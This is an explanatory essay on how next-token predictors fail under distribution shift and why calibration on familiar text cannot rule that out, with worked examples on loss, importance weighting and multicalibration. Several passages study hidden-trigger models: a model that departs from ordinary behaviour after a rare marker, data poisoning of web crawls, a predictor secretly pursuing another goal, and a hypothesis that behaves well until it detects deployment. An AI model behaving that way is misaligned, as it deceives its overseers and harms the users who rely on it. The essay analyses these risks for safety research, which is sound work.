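# Distribution shift in next-token predictors: how they fail when the data change, and why calibration cannot rule it out

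## What a next-token predictor learns, and what it means for its data to change

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all current ones begin as next-token predictors, which use the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train the model on a very large body of documents, and it learns the statistics of those documents. Distribution shift is any difference between the source of the training text and the source of the text the model is used on. After a shift, the model still produces probabilities, and it can assign very high ones to wrong continuations. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, seems like a natural safeguard, and language models are often well calibrated when researchers test them on familiar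 text.

### From a context to a probability

A neural network takes the text so far, called the context, and computes a score for each token in a fixed vocabulary. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are all positive and add up to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability might go to "Paris", a little to "a" or "located", and a tiny amount to every other token. The same calculation produces a full set of probabilities for any context, even a string of random keystrokes, and nothing in it marks such a context as strange. Developers have to add any mechanism for abstention, which means declining to predict on an input.

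A model's probability for a whole document is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it (Wagner and Abend, 2025, *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*). If the tokens of a three-token document get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the document gets 1/64. Over thousands of tokens the product becomes extremely small, so practitioners add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities instead. This sum is the log loss, and lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, and the three tokens have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token given one chance in a million adds about 20 bits, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

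### What the average loss is made of

Call the training distribution P, meaning the source of text, with its frequencies, from which the training data came. Call the model M. Training adjusts the network so as to lower the average log loss over text from P, a quantity also known as cross-entropy. It splits into two parts. Writing 1/M(x) as 1/P(x) times P(x)/M(x), and averaging over P, gives

average of log 1/M(x) = average of log 1/P(x) + average of log P(x)/M(x)

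The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, the average loss that even a perfect model would have. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between source and model, the extra loss from M differing from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the source exactly. Since the entropy doesn't depend on the model, training can lower the average loss only by lowering the KL divergence.

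Suppose a source emits only two tokens, "yes" three-quarters of the time and "no" the rest. Its entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.81 bits per token. The table gives the losses of three models on this source and on a reversed source, where "no" comes up three-quarters of the time.

| Source (yes/no) | Model (yes/no) | Average log loss | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 75/25 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
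| 75/25 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 75/25 | 90/10 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 25/75 | 75/25 | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 25/75 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 25/75 | 90/10 | 2.53 | 0.81 | 1.72 |

After the reversal, the model that fitted the original source perfectly does worse than the coin-flipper, which learned nothing. The overconfident 90/10 model, which did better than the coin-flipper before the reversal, now does far worse than both.

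Nobody knows the entropy of real text. OpenAI's blog post *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the average log loss of several of the company's models on its internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced new mathematical results. The post acknowledges that the lowest possible loss on this code is unknown. Average log loss depends on both the model and the text, and the post warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what their training data contained.

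This makes a rise in loss harder to interpret. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that changes of language, domain or task can increase a model's perplexity (the exponential of its average log loss), sometimes abruptly when the new text is in another language or full of jargon. But loss can also rise because the new text is inherently harder to predict. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of 3.32 bits per digit on random decimal digits. Only the KL part of an increase reflects the model's error, and with natural text an observer can usually measure only the total.

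### Base models and fine-tuned models

A base model has had only the training described so far, called pretraining. It estimates how people write rather than how the world is. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the same log loss but changes where the text comes from. A developer who wants an assistant collects instructions paired with helpful responses, and training moves the model's predictions towards the statistics of that collection. A base model fine-tuned this way on legal contracts is still a next-token predictor, but it now predicts the text of contracts.

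In preference tuning, developers instead score whole responses with a reward, often derived from human judgements, and adjust the model to raise the score. Wagner and Abend show how this changes the probabilities, using the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model of faithful reports about the coin should put 0.6 on "heads". A model rewarded for correct guesses should put 1.0 there, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. In practice developers also penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained state, so the result lies in between. A tuned model's token probabilities therefore need not be estimates of any frequency, which makes failures of prediction easier to study in base models.

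### Kinds of shift

Q is the deployment distribution, the source of the text the model receives in use. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Machine-learning researchers classify shifts by splitting each example into an input x and an output y. For a next-token predictor, x is the context and y is what follows. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the usual three categories.

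In covariate shift, the contexts change but the right continuation of each context stays the same. This happens when a model meets a new topic, as when one trained on newspapers is given veterinary notes, even though vets write as they always did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The paper suggests that this wording may be unlikely in training data and may lead certain models to answer wrongly. Inputs that are absent or very rare under P are off-distribution. A model can do badly on them even though the correct answers haven't changed, because the training loss is an average weighted by frequency. If a context makes up a millionth of the data, an excess loss of 20 bits on it adds only 0.00002 bits to the average, so training does almost nothing to correct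 it.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the text that goes with each answer stays the same. For example, clinic reports might end in "positive" or "negative", with fever mentioned in 80% of the positive reports and 20% of the negative ones. If a tenth of all reports are positive, a report that mentions fever ends in "positive" 31% of the time. If an outbreak raises the share of positive reports to half, that figure rises to 80%. A predictor that learned 31% would then greatly underestimate the probability of "positive". Someone who knew the new share of positives could correct its predictions without retraining it.

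No such shortcut exists for concept shift, where the link between context and continuation itself changes. The survey gives the example of a model trained before 2023, which may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The link can also vary by place. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points to the names for soft drinks, which differ across regions of the United States. Slang can also change the link, as when a word of abuse becomes praise.

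*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, uses "label shift" for what most authors call concept shift. It also points out that adding an indicator of the domain to the input can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. The Messi question has two answers over time, but only one once a date is attached. Whether the change is a concept shift or a covariate shift therefore depends on how much information the context contains. If the training text covers both dates, the shift may vanish. If it stops before the later date, the question with that date is only off-distribution, but the model has no facts to answer it with.

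### Accident, malice, and where the change enters

Some shifts happen without anyone choosing them, as time passes or a product gains new users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the English prompts by period, type of user and place. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places 0.05, on a similarity score that falls towards 0 as two sets of text diverge. They also fine-tuned three base models on one group's prompts and answers, and compared each result with a copy fine-tuned on data matching the test prompts. Another language model judged which response was better. The mismatched copy lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and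 88% when the mismatch was between types of user.

The 73% is a rate of defeats, not a fall in accuracy, and it counts narrow and wide defeats equally. Covariate shift may also explain only part of the result, because WildChat's answers came from various OpenAI models. If the mix of models differed between periods or groups, the answers used for training changed along with the questions.

A malicious shift is one that a person or process selects because it makes the predictor fail. An automated search that tries thousands of contexts and keeps those with the worst predictions would qualify, even if nobody meant harm. Unlike in other shifts, Q now depends on M. Against the 90/10 model in the table, the worst possible source emits "no" every time, for a loss of 3.32 bits per token. The average loss over accidental shifts is a poor guide to the loss under a shift that an opponent picked after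 studying the model. The distinction between malicious and accidental failures also divides research communities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, leaves out flaws such as inaccuracy that cause failures without an adversary.

The same taxonomy distinguishes adversarial inputs to a working system from manipulation of its training data, and the distinction also applies to accidental changes. The divergence between Q and M can grow because Q changes or because M does. In the first case, a trained model is given new text. In the second, the training text changes, and the model fits it and predicts ordinary text badly. An attacker might plant documents in a web crawl, or the crawl might fill up with some new kind of page. Researchers also change the training text on purpose, by fine-tuning a base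 model on continuations that would be unusual in ordinary text. If every question in the fine-tuning set is followed by a wrong answer, a model that puts high probability on wrong answers has fitted its latest training distribution well, and its loss is high only on other text.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Kalai and colleagues trace this strict definition to a 1982 paper on weather forecasting by the statistician A. P. Dawid. In weather forecasting, it means that rain should fall on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a next-token predictor, the event is that a particular token comes next. The figures below are invented and describe a model with one fault.

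| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 70% | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The most common summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over groups of predictions like these rows. Here it is 2 percentage points, even though the gap in one row is 10. Like the average loss, it describes the model's performance on the distribution from which the predictions were sampled.

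A predictor can also be calibrated without knowing much. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day is calibrated without ever looking at the sky. Calibration also depends on what counts as an event. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens, and compares the share of the largest group with how often its answer is correct. Another test, for long outputs, is whether the entropy of the text a model generates roughly equals its log loss on real text. According to *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), a small divergence between the model and the source may not keep this gap small in the worst case.

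On familiar text, base models tend to be calibrated in the ordinary sense. If a model put 70% on continuations that turned up only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its log loss, and training on log loss tends to find such easy improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They found that base models were reliably calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering, and versions tuned to follow instructions, were not reliably calibrated in this way.

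## Theory: what the training data leave undecided

Rare text contributes very little to the average training loss, so two models can have indistinguishable losses and still disagree completely about text that is rare or absent in training. Simple algebra shows how large the resulting error can be after a shift.

### Reweighting the loss

Write ℓ(x) for a model's log loss on a document x, and P(x) and Q(x) for the probability of that document in training and in deployment. The average loss under Q is the sum of Q(x)ℓ(x) over all documents. As long as P(x) isn't zero, multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) changes nothing:

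loss under Q = sum of Q(x) × ℓ(x) = sum of P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each document's loss is multiplied by Q(x)/P(x). This factor is called the density ratio, or the importance weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the identity is textbook material. New training methods still start from it, such as the one in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026).

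In the earlier example, the source emits "yes" three-quarters of the time and the model matches it perfectly, so the model's loss is 0.415 bits on "yes" and 2 bits on "no". If the source reverses and emits "yes" only a quarter of the time, the density ratio is 1/3 for "yes" and 3 for "no". The reweighted average loss is 0.75 × 1/3 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 3 × 2, or 1.60 bits, the same as the loss computed directly on the reversed source.

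Log loss is never negative, so the identity also gives a guarantee. If no document is more than r times as likely under Q as under P, the loss under Q is at most r times the loss under P. This is useful only when r is small, and r grows very fast with document length. Suppose each token of a 1,000-token document is just 10% more likely under Q than under P, given the tokens before it. The whole document is then 1.1 to the power of 1,000 times as likely, a number with 42 digits. The model may still do well on a document with such a huge ratio, but a low training loss gives no assurance that it will.

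### Text that training never includes

When P(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined and the document drops out of the training average. Fang and colleagues prove that, for any model, the reweighted training loss is then strictly lower than the true loss under Q, because it leaves out some positive losses. They illustrate this with coloured points on a grid of four squares. The training data cover only the two left-hand squares, while the test data cover all four. A classifier trained by reweighting also classifies the right-hand squares correctly under one arrangement of the colours, but fails completely under another. Their own method handles both arrangements by adding a few examples from the missing squares to the training set, which a developer can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

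Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an even simpler case. Points in the upper half of a square have the label 1, and points in the lower half have the label 0. The training points all come from the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so a rule that assigns 1 to the upper half and a rule that assigns 1 to the left half both classify every training point correctly. The second rule misclassifies every point in the other two quarters. Moving to those quarters is a pure covariate shift because the correct label for each point stays the same. No amount of extra training data from the original two quarters would help to choose between the rules.

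*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of what the training data leave undecided in language models, called extrapolation uncertainty. Among all models in a given class that agree exactly on every training context, it is the largest disagreement between any two about the next token, over all contexts within a chosen distance of the training data. It runs from 0 to 1. If the class contains every possible way of assigning probabilities to tokens, the uncertainty is 1 as soon as a single unseen context is in range. Any lower value then has to come from restrictions on the class, because the models being compared already agree on all the training data.

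### A marker in one document in a billion

A context with a very small probability has nearly the same effect as one with exactly zero probability. The problem therefore matters in practice, even if people write such varied text that few contexts have a probability of exactly zero.

Two base models, A and B, could give identical predictions except after a rare marker, such as a particular string of characters. In the training distribution, one document in a billion contains the marker, and ordinary text follows it. Model A predicts ordinary text there. Model B predicts unusual continuations, so its loss on each marked document is 1,000 nats higher than A's. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) B's predictions needn't look absurd, because 1,000 nats spread evenly over 500 tokens is 2 nats per token, which means that B gives each actual token about a seventh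 of the probability that A gives it.

In training, the average difference between the models is 1,000 nats divided by a billion, or a millionth of a nat per document. Now suppose that half of the documents in deployment carry the marker. The density ratio for marked documents is one half divided by one billionth, or 500 million, and the difference becomes

0.000001 × 500,000,000 = 500 nats per document

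Testing is unlikely to reveal this. A test set of ten million documents from the training distribution has about a 1% chance of containing the marker, and testers would need about three billion documents for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A training set of 100 million documents has about a 90% chance of not containing the marker, in which case the two models have exactly the same training loss.

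Knowing Q in advance would barely help. Suppose the testers know that half of all documents will carry the marker, and reweight their ten million test documents to estimate B's extra loss. About 99% of such test sets would contain no marked document and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others would contain one, whose weight of 500 million would bring the estimate to 50,000 nats. The estimates average out to the correct 500 nats, but no single test would give a figure close to that. Johansson and colleagues make the general point that reweighted estimates vary wildly where P is small and don't work at all where it is zero.

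A shift this extreme could happen by accident, for example if a popular new program began adding a formerly rare header to every file. It would be much easier to cause on purpose, since anyone who knew the marker could type it.

### The same gap in trained networks

The marker example proves that a model like B can exist, but doesn't show whether training would produce one in practice. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for the gap in real networks, using a simple language whose rules they knew completely. Every string in the language has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in training, and the training distribution doesn't define a correct continuation. A model could still follow the first rule by adding enough b's to even out the numbers.

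The researchers trained three groups of small transformers (the standard architecture for language models). The first had only the usual training. The second and third each had an extra training term on rule-breaking prompts, which taught the second group to leave the numbers unequal and the third to make them equal.

| Training | Loss on held-out text | Prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
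| Usual | 0.0215 | 44% |
| Extra examples with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are almost the same, but the behaviour is completely different. The 0% and 83% results were trained for deliberately, so they show what a low loss allows. The first row shows ordinary training, where the results ranged from 34% to 63% over 20 runs that differed only in their random seed. An untrained network scores zero, so ordinary training did produce some tendency to follow the first rule, though nothing in the loss specifically rewarded it.

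Reizinger and colleagues also prove a result similar to the rare-marker example for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. They start from an idealised source of text for which a perfect predictor has this ability. They then swap the order of the predictor's two most likely answers, but only on prompts that consist of n examples and a question. The altered predictor gets the question wrong. But long lists of examples are rare in the source, with a probability of at most cⁿ for some c below 1, so the KL divergence shrinks exponentially as n grows. If c is one half, a prompt with 30 examples is no more common than the marker.

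*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) calls it unrealistic to assume that training a language model has a single best solution, so even a very low loss may not determine the model. Loss can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes a task on which a next-token predictor has a large KL divergence from its source, yet gives good answers enough probability that sampling several and keeping the best one works well.

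### Why an average may not be enough

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that if all we know about a model is that its developers trained it on prediction, it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution", and there is nothing we can safely do with it. Any safe use requires some idea of what the model computes internally. The paper lists several possibilities: a loose collection of heuristics, a model of the world from which it works out what people would write, or an agent with some other goal that predicts well during training because doing so serves that goal. All of these might predict ordinary text well, but they could behave differently on any other text.

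Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that for some uses a guarantee about average performance is the wrong goal. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. A system that handles a billion documents a day and fails terribly on one in a billion will do so about once a day, even if the data don't shift and its average performance is excellent. He wants assurance that a system will never fail too badly, not even on new distributions or with small probability.

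He also describes how one could get this in principle. Developers have an oracle, perhaps a human reviewer, that can judge whether any transcript of the system's behaviour is catastrophic. They go through every possible situation, real or invented, add each catastrophe they find to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until there are none left. The search doesn't depend on P, so it covers rare situations as thoroughly as common ones. But it is too large to carry out, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token contexts has nearly 4,700 digits. As practical substitutes, Christiano suggests training an adversary to look for failures, proving properties of the network mathematically, and inspecting its internal workings, but he doesn't think any of them is sufficient yet. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* takes another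 approach, which is to estimate how likely an unseen failure is.

The definition of a catastrophe matters a lot, because nobody can guarantee a low log loss in the worst case. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must give at least one of them a probability of 1/50,000 or less, and an opponent can always choose that token. Christiano counts a transcript as a catastrophe only if the system made a terrible decision in circumstances it should have been able to handle. He also separates failures where the system is merely confused from those where it competently pursues the wrong goal, and thinks that only the second kind needs ruling out in every case. He has some hope of doing so, because training makes a network competent only through parts that do something on the training data. For example, if Model B writes fluently after the marker, it is using the same machinery that it uses on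 ordinary text, so someone who inspected the network might find that machinery without ever having seen the marker.

LessWrong's reference page *distributional shifts* argues that a learning theory would not solve the problem just by dropping the assumption that training and deployment share a distribution. Its example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that does not assume a fixed distribution. It considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis, gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. If a 1,000-bit program predicts some sequence correctly, Solomonoff induction's total loss on that sequence exceeds the program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is.

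But the bound measures error in bits, regardless of how much harm each error does. One of the hypotheses may be a program that matches the correct predictions until an error would do great harm, and then departs from them. Data from before that point provide no evidence against it. The predictor will quickly drop it afterwards, adding perhaps a few bits to the total error, but the harm will already be done. However, the program needs some way to distinguish training, where errors have no consequences, from use, where they do. A date later than any in the training text might be enough.

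### Does training prefer simple solutions?

These arguments show that bad models can fit the data, but not that training is likely to find them. Most researchers think that neural networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to fit their training data with simple functions, and this would count heavily against model B. B has to contain everything in A, plus a description of the marker and of what to do after it. Picking out a one-in-a-billion string takes about 30 bits. If each extra bit halves a solution's chances, as in Solomonoff induction, that alone makes B about a billion times less likely than A. B would probably arise only if something pushed training towards it, such as fine-tuning on odd text.

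I find that hard to dismiss, but simplicity only decides between models that fit the training data equally well, and it can favour the wrong one. Suppose the marker does mean something, for example that the text after it is in code, but happens not to appear in the training set. Simplicity then favours model A, which is wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as finding the shortest combined description of the model and the data, so a learner adopts a more complicated model once it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. At 1,000 nats per document, a single marked document might justify a fairly elaborate exception, but without any marked documents an exception doesn't shorten the description of the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks, some quite ordinary, where standard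 networks' bias towards simple functions is not the best one.

Hubinger and colleagues also rely on simplicity, though they express doubts about the argument. They argue that the goal of predicting text is very easy to specify in a model that has already learned how the world works, so an honest predictor would be at most slightly more complex than an agent with a hidden goal. But a predictor also needs a description of how events in the world become training text. One such description is "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", but many others fit the same data and differ about later years or about text that no human wrote. An agent that works out the most useful answer each time wouldn't need to store any of these descriptions, so it might be simpler. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping data collection as straightforward as possible, so that the intended description is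 also short.

Developers can also build in a preference of their own. Cen and colleagues randomly alter each context before it reaches the model, both in training and in use, for example by inserting synonyms. If the alterations turn every unseen context into something that could equally have come from a seen one, then all models that agree on the training data must agree everywhere, and the extrapolation uncertainty falls to zero. In tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, this mostly improved the quality of generated text, including on collections unlike the training set. However, models that agree can still be wrong. For example, deleting the marker makes A and B agree, which helps if the marker is meaningless but hurts if it indicates that the next page is in code.

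### Networks that could learn either of two groups

Whether simplicity decides these cases is partly an empirical question, and one experiment tests it under clean conditions using groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few axioms. Examples are the hours on a clock, combined by addition, and the shuffles of a deck, combined by performing one after another. Researchers chose pairs of groups that had the same elements but different rules, which agreed on between half and three-quarters of all combinations. They trained small networks only on the combinations where the two rules agreed. Both rules therefore fit the training data perfectly, and only the remaining combinations could show which one a network had learned.

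In the first comparison, one of the groups was the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Of 100 networks that differed only in their initial random weights, about 4% learned this group and 6% learned its rival. The other 90% or so memorised the training data and learned neither. With so few successes, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance. A larger run used 10,000 networks and the 24 rearrangements of four objects. Of these networks, 6.5% learned the rearrangements, 0.5% the rival group, and 93% neither.

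An ordinary test would not have revealed these differences. Networks trained on a random 60% of the shared combinations always got the held-out shared combinations right, but they generalised in several different ways outside the training distribution.

The researchers then checked whether simplicity could account for the 13-to-1 preference in the larger run. They measured the size of each network's weights, its final training loss, and its local learning coefficient, which estimates the complexity of a solution from how the loss behaves around the trained weights. Networks that had learned the favoured group tended to score somewhat lower on all three, as expected. But many networks that had learned neither group also had low complexity and low loss, perhaps because they had found some other simple solution that nobody recognised. The complexity estimate also rose and fell with the training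 loss, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. All three measurements were taken after training, so they fall far short of a way to predict in advance which of two rules a network will learn.

Attempts at that kind of prediction had mixed results. In one pair of groups, the order of combination mattered only in the second, and networks learned only the first, which is intuitively simpler. The researchers warn that this may be a coincidence, since they found no measure of a group's complexity that consistently predicted which group the networks would learn. In another pair, order made no difference in either group, and no network learned either.

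Even a network that has learned the right rule can lose it with further training. The researchers continued training networks that had fully learned the rearrangements of five objects from a representative sample, now using only the shared combinations. About 7% partly lost the rule while making no errors on the data they were training on. A few later recovered it.

These networks had a single hidden layer and at most about 80,000 parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. But variation between runs also appears in other architectures. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* trained networks on data that fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical one. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers learned different rules depending on their training settings and random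 seed.

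## Theory: why calibration on familiar data says little about unfamiliar data

A low average loss does not determine how a model behaves on rare text. This would matter less if the model's probabilities fell whenever it was likely to be wrong, because a user could then rely on its confident predictions and check the rest. Calibration can support this kind of reliance only on the distribution of text for which it holds. A model that is perfectly calibrated on one source of text is right 90% of the time when it puts 90% on its answers there, but it can be badly miscalibrated on another source.

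Consider a model that always assigns 90% probability to its preferred answer. On common cases, which make up 99% of the data, that answer is right ten times in eleven, or 90.9% of the time. On the other 1%, it is always wrong. Overall, the model is right 0.99 × 90.9% = 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on this data. If the rare cases grow to 80% of the data, it will be right only about 18% of the time while still assigning 90% probability to its answers.

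| Distribution | Common cases | Rare cases | Stated probability | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Shifted | 20% | 80% | 90% | 18% |

The model performs as before on each kind of case, but the change in the mixture has raised its calibration error from zero to 72 percentage points. Comparing its stated probabilities with overall frequencies on the familiar data could not have revealed this risk, because the two agreed exactly.

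*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) uses a standard result that splits average loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain if each stated probability were replaced with the frequency observed at that probability. On the familiar data, the model's log loss is 0.47 bits, all of it refinement error. On the shifted data, it is 2.75 bits, of which 2.06 are calibration error. A model that could tell the rare cases from the common ones would have a loss of 0.44 bits on the familiar data, so the calibrated model has 0.03 bits of avoidable loss there, which its calibration error of zero doesn't measure.

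### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

Base models are often calibrated on familiar text, and the likely reason also suggests where calibration should stop holding. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step mechanism for this calibration, but they fully prove only the first step.

A model's confidence here is the share of its sampled answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning. A simple correction uses only this confidence to raise or lower the probability of every answer in that group. In the earlier example of a model that is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the correction would reduce the average loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution if and only if no such correction would lower its average loss on that distribution.

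A correction based only on the predicted probability of 90% has to treat the common and rare cases in the table alike. No such correction helps on the familiar data, but on the shifted data, replacing 90% with 18% would reduce the loss by 2.06 bits per prediction.

The second step is to assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned correction that would further reduce the loss. An earlier theorem partly supports this. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks produces a model that those corrections cannot improve. But a correction that matters only on very rare text would barely reduce the training loss, so training has little incentive to learn it.

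The third step concerns which corrections are easy for a model that writes one token at a time. Answers with the same meaning can begin with different tokens, so a model that needs to make one meaning less likely has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. To do this, it must be able to estimate from the start which answer it will end up giving. Nakkiran and colleagues show that if the model had such estimates throughout the answer, a small addition to the network would be enough to make the correction. They also tested the idea on base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, training a small add-on for each to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a school maths question alone. Calibration tended to be worse where this was harder to learn.

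The mechanism predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer briefly. It doesn't predict calibration for models that reason step by step, because the final answer often isn't settled until the reasoning is done, or for models tuned with a reward, because their training no longer minimises log loss. The results described earlier, from more than 650 evaluations with 50 sampled answers to each question, mostly follow this pattern. Among base models that answered briefly, larger ones were no better calibrated than smaller ones. The miscalibrated instruction-tuned models were usually overconfident. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, the version with preference tuning was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version with only supervised fine-tuning, both of which were trained on log loss.

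Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on maths. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. A model can therefore be miscalibrated and still give very good answers, so miscalibration doesn't measure how often a model fails.

These tests also assume that no easy corrections remain on each test set separately, as Nakkiran and colleagues say in a footnote. Pretraining lowers the loss on the whole pretraining distribution, but each test set is a distribution of its own. A model could be overconfident about trivia and underconfident about maths, and still be calibrated on the two together. The researchers find the assumption plausible if the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. They wouldn't necessarily expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions,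 because it doesn't meet this condition.

Their four test sets cover school maths, competition maths, trivia and short factual questions. Such material is plentiful on the web, so the results are good evidence about calibration on familiar data but weak evidence about calibration on anything else. One set contains questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models, and base models were calibrated on it too, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to break calibration. Finding out whether calibration holds under an actual shift requires measuring it on shifted data.

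### Calibration within subgroups

One remedy for the model in the table is to check the rare cases separately. Multicalibration does this for many subgroups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness, because a medical risk score can be right on average for all patients but consistently wrong for one group.

To define it, write p(x) for the model's probability of some event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor chooses a collection of weight functions c(x) and a tolerance α. The basic requirement is that, for every c in the collection,

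average over P of c(x) × (y − p(x)) lies between −α and α

For a subgroup, c(x) is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Stricter versions apply the same test separately at each stated probability. In the example, the event is that the model's preferred answer is correct. The common cases contribute 0.99 × (0.909 − 0.9), or +0.009, and the rare cases contribute 0.01 × (0 − 0.9), or −0.009. These cancel out, so the model looks calibrated overall. An audit of the rare cases would detect the problem with a tolerance of 0.001 but miss it with a tolerance of 0.01, even though the model gets every rare case wrong.

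The usual way to achieve multicalibration is a form of boosting, which improves a predictor through many small corrections. An algorithm finds the weight function with the largest error, adjusts the predictions to reduce that error, and repeats until every error it can find is within the tolerance. It uses only the original model's outputs, so it can correct the predictions without retraining the model.

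This also protects against some shifts. By the reweighting identity, the average error under Q equals the average under P of the density ratio times the error. If the density ratio is one of the weight functions, the audit has already limited that quantity. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, consider a researcher who has data from one hospital and wants to estimate average outcomes at others. The standard approach estimates a new density ratio for each hospital and reweights the original data. They prove that a single multicalibrated predictor, built without data from the other hospitals, can do almost as well at all of them if its weight functions cover the reweightings the standard approach would use. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, describe the corresponding result for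 calibration, which is that the predictor stays calibrated after the shift if its weight functions include the density ratio.

This improves on ordinary calibration because nobody has to know in advance which of the covered shifts will happen. If the auditor of the 90% model had included the rare cases as a subgroup and used a small tolerance, the repaired model would give those cases a low probability and would stay close to calibrated however common they became.

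The guarantee is much weaker for very rare subgroups. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, show that when a shift concentrates all the data in one covered subgroup, the limit on the average error is the tolerance α divided by the subgroup's original share of the data. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data, the limit is 10 percentage points. For the marker that appears in one document in a billion, the same tolerance gives a limit of a million, which guarantees nothing, since a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. A tolerance of one ten-billionth would bring the limit back to 10 points, but an auditor would need about 100 billion documents just to see the marker a hundred times.

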